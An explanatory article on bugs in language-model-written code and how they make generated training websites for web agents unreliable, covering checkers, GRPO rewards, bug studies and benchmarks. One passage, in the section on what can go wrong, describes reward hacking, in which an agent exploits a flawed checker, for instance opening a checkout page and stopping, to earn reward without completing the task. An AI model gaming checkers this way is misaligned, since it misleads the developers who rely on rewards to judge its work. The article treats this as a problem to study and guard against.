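# Bugs in code written by language models, and why they make generated training environments unreliable

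## Generated websites as training grounds for AI agents

A web agent is an AI system that operates websites much as a person does, reading pages, clicking, typing and scrolling until it reports that its task is done. Developers train these agents largely through practice, and several research groups now use language models to write entire environments for them to practice in. An environment is the software an agent acts in, in this case a website, together with its data (such as goods or posts), its tasks and the programs that score the agent's attempts.

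Language models make mistakes when they write code. In a website generated to train agents, a bug can fail an agent that completed its task correctly or pass one that did not, and the agent then learns from an incorrect grade.

### Why developers want generated sites

An agent that learns by trial and error makes many mistakes, and on a live website these can affect real people, for example through an unwanted order or a comment under a stranger's post. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) describe this danger in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, along with some more practical obstacles. Live sites are hard to reset, although training requires the agent to attempt the same task many times from the same starting point. They also rarely give feedback that a program can check, because nobody outside the shop can look into its database to see whether an order went through.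 Some developers ask a second language model to judge the attempt instead, but that model also makes errors.

Site owners also resist automated visitors. Many use CAPTCHAs, puzzles designed to keep them out, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent, as Barber and Denain note in a survey of the training-environment industry for the research group Epoch AI. Even Google, which knows the live web better than most, has built a sealed internet for testing and training its web agents, according to *Google crea un internet aislado y realista* (2026), a November report by the Spanish news agency Europa Press.

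People can build enclosed sites by hand, but slowly. WebArena, a widely used set of practice sites, has five sites and 812 tasks. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best record of how long such work takes. It presents 369 tasks for ordinary desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on them over three months, or nearly five hours a task. The programs already existed, so the students spent the time finding tasks, preparing the files and windows each task starts from, and writing and testing the checks. A single check took about two hours. They spent about 400 of those hours double-checking, and Xie and colleagues still thought that more time would remove more wrong verdicts. Careful human work is the right standard of comparison for generated environments, but it also contains errors.

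Website replicas are also expensive to buy. SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip and AI industries, puts the price of one at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's 18 sources mentioned prices around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product like Slack, and several agreed that each task costs $200 to $2,000.

*InfiniteWeb* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating a complete site with OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $1.93 on average and took a median of about 20 minutes. Chae and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to copy 149 real sites from screenshots and write 7,400 tasks for them, at an average of $3.60 and 83.5 minutes per site, including debugging. For the price of one bought replica, a laboratory could generate five to ten thousand sites. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of generation, since buyers are also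 paying for fidelity and quality control.

Generating websites at low cost matters because agents need varied training. An agent that practises on five sites may learn those five sites rather than how websites work. When Ziyun Zhang and colleagues raised the number of generated training tasks from 200 to 600, their agent's success on OSWorld kept rising, even though OSWorld consists of desktop tasks and the agent trained only on websites. However, they had tested and repaired the sites first, so the result supports training on checked sites but doesn't show how well unchecked ones would work.

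### The parts of a generated site

A compact description comes from Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, who write an environment as

E = (P, L, D, T)

where P is the set of pages, L the links between them, D the stored data and T the tasks. Each task has an instruction for the agent and a condition that a program can test. The program that tests it is the checker: it decides whether an attempt succeeded and sets the reward. Papers also call it an evaluator, verifier, grader or judge.

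Take an online bookstore, which is also the example that Ziyun Zhang and colleagues use for the short description from which their system builds a site. Its pages are a home page, a list of search results, a page for each book, a cart and a checkout. The links lead from one to the next. The stored data hold a catalogue of titles and prices, the contents of the cart and a list of completed orders. One task reads "buy a book under $20", and a customer would do it in four steps:

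1. search the catalogue;
2. open the product page of a book that costs less than $20;
3. add the book to the cart;
4. check out.

When the agent stops, the checker searches the completed orders and returns 1 if any is for a book priced below $20, and 0 otherwise.

These parts have to fit together. The search page must read prices in the format the catalogue uses, the cart must pass the right book to the checkout, and the checker must look for the order where the checkout saves it. InfiniteWeb therefore has the model write the tasks first, then derive from them one description of the data and of functions such as "add to cart". Every page then uses that description.

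The agent sees much less of a site's data than the checker does. InfiniteWeb's sites keep their data in the browser's own storage, which a script on the home page fills with the generated catalogue. Chae and colleagues give each site a real database and a small software library that the checker can use to query it. In both designs, the agent works from the visible page. If a bookstore site displays "order placed" without saving the order, the agent has no reason to try again, and the checker finds no order.

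### How an agent learns from practice

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by having it attempt a task, scoring the attempt and adjusting the agent accordingly. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In a web agent, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the instruction and the current page and assigns a probability to each possible next action, such as a click on "add to cart". The network's parameters determine those probabilities. The agent that Chenghao Zhang and colleagues trained has fewer than ten million parameters, while the one trained on InfiniteWeb's sites has about seven billion.

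A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In the bookstore, the agent might type "novel" into the search box, open the third result, add it to the cart, check out and stop. The checker then gives the rollout a reward, and the training program updates the parameters to make actions in high-scoring rollouts more probable and actions in low-scoring ones less probable. The reward doesn't show which click was a mistake, and the agent learns about the task only through rewards, over many thousands of rollouts.

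How much a given reward moves the policy depends on the training method. Ziyun Zhang and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO has the agent attempt the same task several times, eight times in their case, and compares the rewards within that group. Each rollout receives an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward, the mean is the group's average reward, and the standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes the rollout's actions more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

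Suppose two of eight attempts to buy a cheap book succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65. A rare success therefore changes the policy more than a common one, which is sensible as long as the agent actually completed the task.

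If all eight attempts get the same reward, every r equals the mean and every advantage is zero. As Barber and Denain point out, GRPO therefore learns nothing from a task when every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Their interviewees wanted tasks on which at least 2 or 3 per cent of attempts succeed, partly because a success rate of zero could mean that the task is impossible.

A dense reward, which gives credit for intermediate steps instead of only 0 or 1 at the end, is one way to distinguish between rollouts that all fail the task. The bookstore checker could award a quarter of a point for each of the four steps, so a rollout that filled the cart would score higher than one that never got past the search page. InfiniteWeb's checkers use a similar scheme. For a restaurant site's newsletter, one of them awards 0.35 for a sign-up attempt with a valid address and the right option, 0.30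 if the site has stored a matching record, and 0.35 if it has also registered the confirmation. Such a checker has more conditions that could be coded incorrectly than one that checks only the final order.

Some projects use training methods other than GRPO. Chenghao Zhang and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that compares rewards with a learned prediction of how well the agent will do. Chae and colleagues trained the agent to imitate only the rollouts that the checker had passed. With all of these methods, the agent learns from whatever the environment scores as success, even if the score is wrong.

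### What can go wrong, in the field's terms

Naive synthesis means having a model generate an environment and using it without testing whether its tasks can be completed and whether the checker scores them correctly. A strong model could in principle generate a bookstore website that would pass both tests on the first attempt, but the developer would not know this without running them.

A task is feasible if some sequence of available actions completes it on the site as built. A task is blocked if a fault in the environment makes it impossible to complete. For example, if the checkout button in an online bookstore does nothing when the agent clicks it, the task "buy a book under $20" is blocked, even if the catalogue lists many books under that price.

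To tell the two apart, Chenghao Zhang and colleagues use a search. A program starts from the task's opening state and tries every available action, then every action from each resulting state, up to a fixed number of steps. If the checker returns 1, meaning success, at any point, the task counts as executable. Otherwise it counts as blocked. This is a reasonable working test, but it can misclassify tasks. A sound task counts as blocked if it needs more steps than the limit or if its checker never returns 1. An impossible task counts as executable if its checker returns 1 before the agent has done anything.

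OSWorld deliberately includes 30 impossible tasks, many built around features that the software has dropped or never had, and the agent earns its reward by declaring the task infeasible. When a bug blocks a task in a generated bookstore, the agent earns no reward for declaring it infeasible, because the task's author believed it could be done.

Checkers make two kinds of error. A false negative is a correct rollout scored as a failure, for example when the agent buys a $15 paperback and receives 0. A false positive is an incorrect rollout scored as a success, for example when the agent buys a $35 atlas, or nothing, and receives 1. A score of 0 on a blocked task is accurate, because the agent bought no book, but no policy could have scored higher.

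A policy that learns to exploit a false positive is reward hacking, which means obtaining reward through a flaw in the task or checker instead of doing what the designer intended. If the bookstore's checker tested only whether the checkout page had opened, an agent could learn to open that page and stop. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

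### The claim about naive synthesis

In *InfiniteWeb*, first released in January 2026, Ziyun Zhang and colleagues write that code from language models frequently contains bugs, "making naively synthesized environments unsuitable for agent learning". The sentence also appears in the version that the Association for Computational Linguistics published that July. According to the introduction, a website function takes several coordinated steps, and bugs compound over a long task. This makes the rewards wrong, which can destabilise reinforcement learning.

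They cite no study to support the sentence, though people in the industry say similar things. A researcher at an AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". Vibe coding means letting a model write software and accepting it without much scrutiny. This is one person's impression, though that person is well placed to judge. Chenghao Zhang and colleagues also argue that raw generated sites cause failures that are then counted against the agent. Both research groups were presenting a remedy, which gave them a reason to describe the raw sites harshly.

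The claim assumes both that bugs affect the agent's tasks and that they corrupt the reward, and either assumption could be wrong. Bugs may be frequent without affecting the tasks. Ziyun Zhang and colleagues themselves point out that an agent uses only the parts of a site that its tasks and habits lead it to, so a fault in the bookstore's gift-card page need not matter to an agent buying a paperback. Bugs that affect a task may also block it without corrupting any reward. With a plain 0-or-1 reward and a sound checker, every rollout of a blocked task scores zero, which gives GRPO no training signal, correct or misleading.

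A false negative wastes computing, and the waste is not small. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, of about $2,400 in computing costs for each task during reinforcement learning. That is more than a thousand times the cost of generating a whole site in InfiniteWeb. A false positive is worse because it teaches the agent to do the wrong thing. Whether generated sites are "unsuitable" for training therefore depends on how many tasks the bugs affect, which kind of error they produce, and how much error a learning algorithm can tolerate before the agent stops improving.

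## Why language models write code with bugs

A generated website is ordinary software, and most of the mistakes that break its tasks are ones that language models also make in other programs. Researchers have sorted thousands of these mistakes by hand. They usually gave a model short programming exercises, tested the answers and worked out why some failed. Most of the models they studied date from 2024 or earlier, so the studies are better evidence of why bugs occur than of how common they are now.

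### Running, passing tests and being correct

Suppose a developer asks for a function that lists all books under a given price, and the model writes this in Python:

```python
def books_under(books, limit):
    return [b for b in books if b["price"] <= limit]
```

The function runs without an error. It also passes a test in which the limit is $20 and the catalogue holds a $15 paperback and a $35 atlas, because it returns only the paperback. But it wrongly includes a $20 book in the list of books under $20, because the model wrote `<=` (at most) instead of `<` (less than).

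Code that runs without an error on one input may still give the wrong result. Tests check the result, but only for the inputs somebody chose. A few examples can't establish that code is correct, because correct code does what it should for every input it receives.

Whether a mistake causes a crash depends on the programming language. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), a study led from the University of Coimbra, examined 86,726 generated programs in C, C++, Java and Rust that had crashed or failed to compile (could not be translated into a form the computer can execute). Numeric overflow occurs when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. Rust, in its debugging mode, stops the program when this happens, while programs in the other three languages usually continue with a wrong value. Overflow makes up 44% of the Rust crashes in the study and roughly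 4 to 5% of the crashes in C, C++ and Java, most likely because Rust exposes overflows that go unnoticed elsewhere. JavaScript, the language of web pages, is also permissive. If a book's record has no price, reading the price gives the value "undefined" and the page keeps running.

### What the bug studies counted

Three studies shaped this research by sorting bugs into types. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2024) sorted the bugs in a random sample of failed functions, which three early models had written for real open-source projects, into ten recurring patterns. For *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia et al., 2024), 22 software engineers spent 2,400 hours classifying failures into three categories: syntax bugs, which break the grammar of the programming language; runtime bugs, which crash the program;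 and functional bugs, which let it finish with the wrong result. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (Chen, Yu et al., 2024) ignored syntax errors, of which it found only 27, and described 17 types of mistake in the remaining code. It also proposed six underlying reasons for the mistakes and tested them by changing the request given to the model.

| Study | Models | Failing code examined | Most common kinds |
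|---|---|---|---|
| Tambon and colleagues | CodeGen, PanGu-Coder, Codex | 333 Python functions | Misread request (21% of labels), missed unusual input (15%) |
| Dou and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 | 5,072 bugs in answers to 1,164 Python problems | Functional bugs, for every model on nearly every problem set |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Failed answers to 2,268 Python and Java questions | Wrong or missing condition (30%), wrong mathematics (14%) |
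| Nogueira and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-4.1-mini and gpt-oss-120b | 86,726 programs that crashed or did not compile | Missing import, mismatched types, list position out of range |

The Coimbra results look different because that study left out programs that finished with a wrong answer. Where researchers included such programs, wrong answers were the most common failure. On the 600 hardest problems that Dou and colleagues used, GPT-4 Turbo produced a functional bug in 39% of cases, a runtime bug in 7% and a syntax bug in about 1%. That failure rate is out of date, but the proportions are still informative because they show that a strong model of its time failed mainly without producing an error message.

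Tambon and colleagues found a related difference between weak and strong models. CodeGen most often wrote a function that did something other than what the request described. Codex, the strongest of the three models they studied, more often wrote the right function but failed to handle an unusual input.

In *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 studies, 78% of which reported functional bugs. They also concluded that simple bugs became rarer in OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, while logic errors persisted. They warn that researchers have studied some of these models far more than others, which affects how many kinds of bug they find in each.

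### Flawed training code

A language model learns to program by predicting the next piece of text in large collections of existing code. Much of that code contains bugs, so a model that has learned to predict it well will sometimes reproduce them. In a 2023 study cited by Chen and colleagues, Kevin Jesse and co-authors found that models reproduce simple one-line bugs, and attributed this to the quality of the training data.

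Training code can also be fine in its original setting and wrong in a new one. This C++ program does not compile:

```cpp
#include <iostream>
int main() {
    std::vector<double> prices;   // needs the line: #include <vector>
}
```

Missing lines of this kind account for 57% of the C++ compilation errors in the Coimbra study but only 8% of those in Java, which loads its basic library automatically. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that some models may have trained on many solutions from LeetCode, a programming practice site where people often leave those lines out. The differences between models fit this idea. Missing imports make up 532 of the 571 C++ compilation errors by Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only one of the 102 by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. However, the researchers did not check this explanation against the training data.

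In *Bridging Generation and Training*, Kaifeng He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 papers and found 12 recurring links between problems in training data and defects in generated code. They treat the data as one of several contributors, alongside the model's design, the wording of the request and the method of choosing each word of output. They say researchers still need to carry out controlled attribution, which would tie a particular defect to a particular flaw in the data.

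### One token after another

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes each token from all the text before it, including what it has just written itself, and in a single pass it can't go back to correct an earlier line. Here is a function that should find the lowest price in the catalogue:

```python
def lowest_price(books):
    lowest = 0                       # the early mistake
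    for b in books:
        if b["price"] < lowest:
            lowest = b["price"]
    return lowest
```

The second line sets `lowest` to 0, and the rest of the code is a standard loop for finding a minimum. No book has a negative price, so the function always returns 0. Once the model has written `lowest = 0`, the standard loop is the most probable continuation, and it does not correct the mistake.

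Dou and colleagues found the reverse of this bug in a function that looks for the largest sum but starts from 0, so it fails if every sum is negative. Because earlier code affects later code, they classified each failed program by its first error. This is a sensible labelling rule, but they did not measure how often an early mistake leads to others.

When Nogueira and colleagues asked language models to reason step by step before writing code, C++ compilation errors fell from 6,706 to 5,909. Missing imports fell by more than a third, which is some indirect evidence that planning helps a model list the parts a program needs. But calls to functions that the program never declared rose from 454 to about 740, perhaps because planning also led to more elaborate programs.

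Coding agents now run and edit their own code, so they can fix an early mistake if something reveals it. `lowest_price` runs without raising an error, so an agent that only looks for error messages will leave the bug in place.

### Requests that leave behaviour unstated

"Remove the duplicated books from the wish list" sounds clear enough, but it has at least two reasonable readings:

```python
wishes = ["Emma", "Dracula", "Emma"]

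list(dict.fromkeys(wishes))                   # ["Emma", "Dracula"]
[w for w in wishes if wishes.count(w) == 1]   # ["Dracula"]
```

In one of Chen and colleagues' exercises, GPT-4 had to write a function that removes every element that occurs more than once. But the function's name was `remove_duplicates`, and GPT-4's code removed only the extra copies. When the researchers gave the function a more explicit name, the model wrote correct code.

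They tested their other explanations similarly, by changing the suspected part of the request and checking whether the new code passed every test. They attributed 56% of the failures to misleading wording, 21% to poor or insufficient examples and 4% to misleading function names, so about four in five were due to the request.

The share of failures attributed to ambiguous problems depends heavily on who classifies them. Dou and colleagues, working with an overlapping set of exercises, attributed less than 1% of cases to an ambiguous problem and most failures to the model's misunderstanding or faulty logic. Chen and colleagues' test can't settle the disagreement, because a clearer request often contains new information. In one exercise, "the same characters" became "the same set of unique characters", which added that the model should ignore how often each character occurs. The model wrote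 correct code from the new wording, but a better programmer might have guessed the intention from the old one.

Some of the bugs in these studies are a matter of interpretation. Chen and colleagues' example of faulty mathematical knowledge is a standard deviation that divides by the number of values instead of that number minus one. Statisticians use the first formula for a whole population and the second for a sample, so the model may have picked the one the test's author did not have in mind.

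Models also fill gaps in their instructions with behaviour that nobody requested. When Codex was asked to return a program's option flags in one line of text, it also sorted them alphabetically and failed the test. Tambon and colleagues assigned about 8% of their labels to unrequested additions like this.

A two-line description of a bookstore website leaves far more unspecified than any of these exercises. It may not specify whether the search ignores capitalization, or whether the cart keeps its contents when the customer closes the page. The model has to decide hundreds of such details, and it may decide one differently when writing the site than when writing the checker.

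### Invented and misused functions

Programs rely heavily on functions that somebody has written elsewhere. A model can produce a call to a function that doesn't exist, usually with a very plausible name:

```python
def checkout(cart, gift):
    if gift:
        add_gift_wrap(cart)     # no file defines this function
    save_order(cart)
```

Language models sometimes call functions that don't exist. Suppose a checkout program calls an undefined function, `add_gift_wrap`, when a customer ticks the gift box. Python looks up the function only when it reaches that line, so the checkout works until a customer ticks the box, then crashes before saving the order. In one of the samples Tambon and colleagues studied, Codex called an undefined function named `find_path_to_glob`. About a tenth of the labels they assigned to bugs were for invented objects and functions.

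Misusing a function that does exist can be harder to notice. The following line is valid in both Java and Python:

```
"Emma;Dracula,Ulysses".split("[;,]")
```

Chen and colleagues saw GPT-4 solve an exercise correctly in Java, then get it wrong in Python by using `[;,]` to split a string of titles. Java's `split` treats `[;,]` as a pattern meaning "a semicolon or a comma" and returns three titles. Python's `split` looks for those four characters in that order, doesn't find them, and returns the whole string as one item. The researchers traced about 6% of failures to incorrect knowledge of this kind, though misused library functions of all sorts made up 11% of the mistakes.

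Such calls were also the most common runtime bug for most of the models that Dou and colleagues tested. Half of the resulting errors came from applying a function to the wrong type of object. To avoid these errors, a model has to correctly identify which functions an object offers and the type and range of values each one accepts.

### Code spread over many files

An invented function is often a guess about code that the model can't see. A model works from the text in its context, which means the request and whatever files the developer or agent has supplied with it. If another file stores prices in cents, a model without that file has no way to know it:

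```python
# catalogue.py
books = [{"title": "Atlas", "price_cents": 3500}]

# search.py
from catalogue import books
cheap = [b for b in books if b.get("price", 0) < 20]
```

Each file looks reasonable alone, but the catalogue calls the field `price_cents`, and `b.get("price", 0)` returns 0 when there is no `price` field. As a result, every book in the shop counts as cheap.

Most of the bug studies avoid this problem by design. Tambon and colleagues excluded functions that depend on other code in the same project, reasoning that even a human programmer would struggle to write them from the description alone. The exercises in the Coimbra study are also self-contained. Gao and colleagues do cite a comparison of GitHub Copilot, Tabnine, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The four assistants did about equally well on self-contained functions but much worse on functions that relied on outside code. The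 drop was largest for ChatGPT and Bard, which had no access to that code.

A current coding agent can open the other files itself, so missing context is less of an obstacle than it was. But a model given all the files can overlook a detail, because the text is long. In one of Chen and colleagues' exercises, GPT-4 had to count vowels, with "y" counting as a vowel only at the end of a word. It got this rule wrong when the rule came at the end of the request and applied it correctly when the researchers moved it earlier. Position explained only about 4% of the failures in their study, but their requests were short.

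Dou and colleagues also found that models missed more format requirements and left more brackets unclosed as problem descriptions grew. The longer descriptions averaged only about 450 tokens, far fewer than the 200,000 that Claude 3 could accept. But the longer problems were also harder, so the study can't show how much of the increase in these errors came from length.

### Tests that cover only some behaviour

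Developers use tests both to train code models and to choose between them. Neither use rewards a model for behaviour that no test examines. An extreme result would look like this, for a shop whose specification gives two examples, $3 shipping for one book and $5 for two:

```python
def shipping(number_of_books):
    if number_of_books == 1:
        return 3
    if number_of_books == 2:
        return 5
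```

The function matches both examples but returns nothing for three books. Real cases are almost as blatant. Codex was asked to write a function for polygons with any number of corners, and the example in the prompt had four. Its code worked only for four corners. Tambon and colleagues call this "prompt-biased code", and Dou and colleagues describe the same problem in newer models.

In these cases, models fit their code to examples in the request. Training on tests could plausibly cause this, since code that handles only the tested inputs earns the same reward as code that handles every input. None of the three 2024 studies examined whether it does.

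There is better evidence that models leave out cases they can handle. GPT-4 wrote a function that failed when its input was missing. Chen and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to consider all possible cases, and the next version handled missing and empty inputs correctly. Such missed cases made up 54% of the misunderstandings and logic errors that Dou and colleagues found on HumanEval+, a popular set of exercises.

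The tests used in this research are also limited. Chen and colleagues' two sets of exercises average seven tests per question in one set and three in the other. Gao and colleagues report that the original HumanEval has gaps in coverage, some incorrect tests and some incorrect reference solutions. A published pass rate can therefore include faulty code and exclude correct code. A website's checker can make the same two errors.

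### Defects in late 2026

Stronger models make far fewer of the mistakes that stop a program from running. On the same C++ exercises in the Coimbra study, Qwen2.5-14B made 2,486 compilation errors, GPT-4.1-mini made 347 and gpt-oss-120b made 102. The older models frequently make basic mistakes such as missing imports, but gpt-oss-120b missed only one import in C++. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that all models frequently make such mistakes, which hardly fits gpt-oss-120b. They acknowledge that the study doesn't include the strongest recent models.

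The remaining bugs tend to be harder to notice. *A Hybrid Approach for EMF Code Generation* (2025) describes a manual review of 200 code samples written by two large Chinese models from that year, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-Coder-480B. Only four samples did not compile. The most common failure in testing was that the code lacked a function the requirements called for.

None of these studies measures how often the best models of late 2026 leave defects in software with many files. The most useful evidence is indirect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm with about 6.5 million lines of code. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told them to double their output of pull requests (proposed changes to a program). By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21, and the firm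 attributed about 90% of them to AI.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. If most of that code had been seriously broken, the developers would have had to undo a lot of it. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the firm's code than a new feature. This is good evidence that recent models can contribute to large, working products, and against the idea that generated code is mostly unusable.

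Reversals are a crude measure of defects, however, because developers often repair a bug with a further change instead of undoing the original. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but the researchers could not tell whether these fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. Meanwhile, the share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

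*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar reduction in review across 224 organisations, where people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. Fewer reviewers will find fewer bugs regardless of the code's quality, so Hao He and colleagues claim only that quality did not suddenly drop.

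Their result also reflects the whole development process, in which a developer submitted each change and an automated reviewer examined most of them. Naive synthesis lacks these safeguards, so its defect rate is probably higher than the firm's record suggests.

Even a low rate can leave a bug somewhere in most sites. Suppose that each function in a generated bookstore is correct with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. If the site has 100 functions, the chance that all of them are correct is

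0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so nearly two sites in three contain at least one bug. A task that uses only ten of the functions has a much better chance of avoiding them:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Real bugs aren't independent, since one wrong field name in the catalogue can break the search, the cart and the checkout together. Even so, the share of sites with a bug doesn't reliably indicate the share of tasks that fail.

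## The faults found in generated web applications

Most of the bug studies covered single functions. A website combines many functions on many pages, and a task such as buying a book involves several of them. The site can therefore fail even if every page looks correct when read alone.

### Pages that have to agree

A model that writes a site page by page has to make the same choices each time. When it doesn't, according to Ziyun Zhang and colleagues, the pages disagree about how to call shared functions, how to format data, or how to manage state, which means whatever the site keeps from one page to the next. A bookstore could easily have two of these faults at once:

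```javascript
// cart.js
function addToCart(customerId, bookId, quantity) { /* saves the book */ }

// book.html
addToCart(12, 1);                        // intended: book 12, one copy
localStorage.setItem("cart", "[12]");    // saves the cart in the browser

// checkout.html
localStorage.getItem("shoppingCart");    // finds nothing
```

The product page passes a book number and a quantity to `addToCart`, but the function expects the customer's number first. JavaScript allows this, so when a customer adds one copy of book 12, the function tries to put book 1 into customer 12's cart. The product page also saves the cart under the name `cart`, but the checkout page reads `shoppingCart`, so it shows an empty cart.

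Mismatched data formats can also cause faults without raising an error. Suppose the catalogue stores a price as the text "$14.99" and the search page compares it with the number 20. JavaScript can't convert the text into a number because of the dollar sign, so the comparison is false and the book is missing from the results for books under $20.

The number of possible clashes of this kind grows quickly with the size of the site. Five pages form ten pairs that might conflict, and 20 pages form 190. The sites that Chenghao Zhang and colleagues generated have 15 to 30 pages each. Not every pair shares data, but this is still a good reason to use a single description of data and functions, as InfiniteWeb does, because each page then has to match one document instead of all the other pages. InfiniteWeb also simplifies the functions. The full version of `addToCart` needs a customer number, a session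 number, a product number and a quantity, but the pages use a version that takes only the product number and quantity and reads the other two values from the browser's storage.

### Four classes of defect

Chenghao Zhang and colleagues sort the defects of generated sites into four classes: structural, semantic, consistency and feasibility. These fragments of a bookstore contain one of each:

```html
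<a href="/checkout">Check out</a>   <!-- structural: /checkout returns 404 -->
<span class="price">TBD</span>      <!-- semantic: should be $29.99 -->
<span class="price">$49</span>      <!-- consistency: $59 on the book's own page -->
<button>Add to cart</button>        <!-- feasibility: clicking does nothing -->
```

A structural defect is a gap in the site's pages and links, such as a link without a target, a page that no link leads to, or a missing search bar. In the bookstore, the model wrote a link to the checkout but no checkout page, so the server returns a 404 "not found" error. This makes every task that requires a purchase impossible.

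Semantic defects are values that make no sense where they appear. Besides "TBD" in place of a price, Chenghao Zhang and colleagues list placeholder text, malformed dates, negative prices and birthdays in the future. Many of these are harmless to an agent. An agent asked to buy a book under $20 can skip the one without a price and choose another. But if the task is to buy that particular book only if it costs less than $30, the agent has to guess whether to buy it.

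In a consistency defect, the application gives two incompatible values for the same thing. For example, the search results might show an atlas at $49 while the atlas's own page shows it at $59. An agent with a $50 budget could reasonably buy it or leave it, and either choice might score 0, depending on which price the checker uses.

A feasibility defect blocks a task because a control or a step is missing or doesn't work. The unresponsive add-to-cart button is particularly hard to notice until somebody tries to buy a book, because the page loads, the links work and the prices agree.

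The classes overlap. A missing add-to-cart button is a structural defect because a page element is absent, but it also makes the purchase infeasible. When defects from several classes block the same task, Chenghao Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the first class that applies, in the order feasibility, structure, consistency, semantics. Comparisons of how many tasks each class blocks therefore depend partly on this rule.

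### Faults on the server and in the database

A task is feasible if at least one route to completing it works, so an agent that takes another route can still fail. Many of the faults on other routes are in code that the agent never sees.

The best description of these hidden faults comes from environments without web pages. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 generate 1,000 environments, each consisting of a database and functions that the agent calls directly, for example to place an order. The typical environment has 35 functions, 18 database tables and about 2,000 lines of code, and resembles the part of an online shop that runs on the server.

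Wang and colleagues inspected the bugs manually and attributed 44% to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as a missing value or a number outside the expected range. Another 14% came from operations that conflicted with the database's rules. Their system had already run each piece of generated code and returned any error messages to GPT-5 for correction. That probably explains why unusual inputs caused such a large share, since a simple test run would have exposed many bugs of other kinds.

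A conflict with a database rule might look like this in the bookstore:

```sql
CREATE TABLE cart (
    customer_id INTEGER,
    book_id     INTEGER,
    quantity    INTEGER,
    UNIQUE (customer_id, book_id)      -- one row per customer and book
);

INSERT INTO cart VALUES (7, 12, 1);    -- first click on "Add to cart": works
INSERT INTO cart VALUES (7, 12, 1);    -- second click: error
```

The table allows only one row for each combination of customer and book, but the code behind the button always inserts a new row. An agent asked to buy two copies of *Emma* could sensibly either change the quantity to 2, which works, or click the button twice, which causes an error.

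Faults like these probably matter more in training than in ordinary use, because an agent that learns by trial and error will submit empty forms, order zero copies and type words into number fields. Wang and colleagues report that most environment errors during their own training were internal errors that particular agent behaviours triggered.

### How well coding agents build working sites

*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether coding agents can build a website from a short description. It has 101 descriptions and 647 tests. One description is of a platform with a cornsilk (pale yellow) background, where people list their skills and search for others by skill. One test for this site is to search for a skill and check that users who have it appear. GPT-4o drafted the tests, and two doctoral students corrected them.

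A separate web agent carries out each test on the finished site and answers "yes", "partial" or "no". The score is

(yes + 0.5 × partial) / all tests

and the agent's answers matched those of human testers in 86 to 94% of cases.

The benchmark's functional tests check whether an operation works, its data display tests check whether the site shows the right information, and its design tests check features such as the colours. Ziyun Zhang and colleagues later used the benchmark to compare InfiniteWeb with three other tools, all running GPT-5: Bolt.diy, an open-source program that helps a model build web applications, and Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI.

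| Tool and model | Functional | Data display | Design | Overall | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt.diy, GPT-4o | 4.7% | 19.6% | 24.6% | 12.8% | Lu and colleagues |
| Bolt.diy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.1% | 26.3% | 52.0% | 26.4% | Lu and colleagues |
| Bolt.diy, DeepSeek-R1 | 21.1% | 29.3% | 44.3% | 27.8% | Lu and colleagues |
| Bolt.diy, GPT-5 | 58.4% | 84.1% | 41.7% | 67.0% | Ziyun Zhang and colleagues |
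| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 67.3% | 87.5% | 61.1% | 74.3% | Ziyun Zhang and colleagues |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 72.8% | 96.2% | 76.4% | 81.2% | Ziyun Zhang and colleagues |
| InfiniteWeb, GPT-5 | 80.9% | 94.1% | 82.8% | 85.6% | Ziyun Zhang and colleagues |

Newer models do much better. With the same tool, Bolt.diy, the overall score rose from 27.8% with DeepSeek-R1 to 67.0% with GPT-5, though the size of the increase is approximate because different research groups ran the tests. Some early failures were very basic. When Bolt.diy used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, 39% of the tests failed because the site didn't start.

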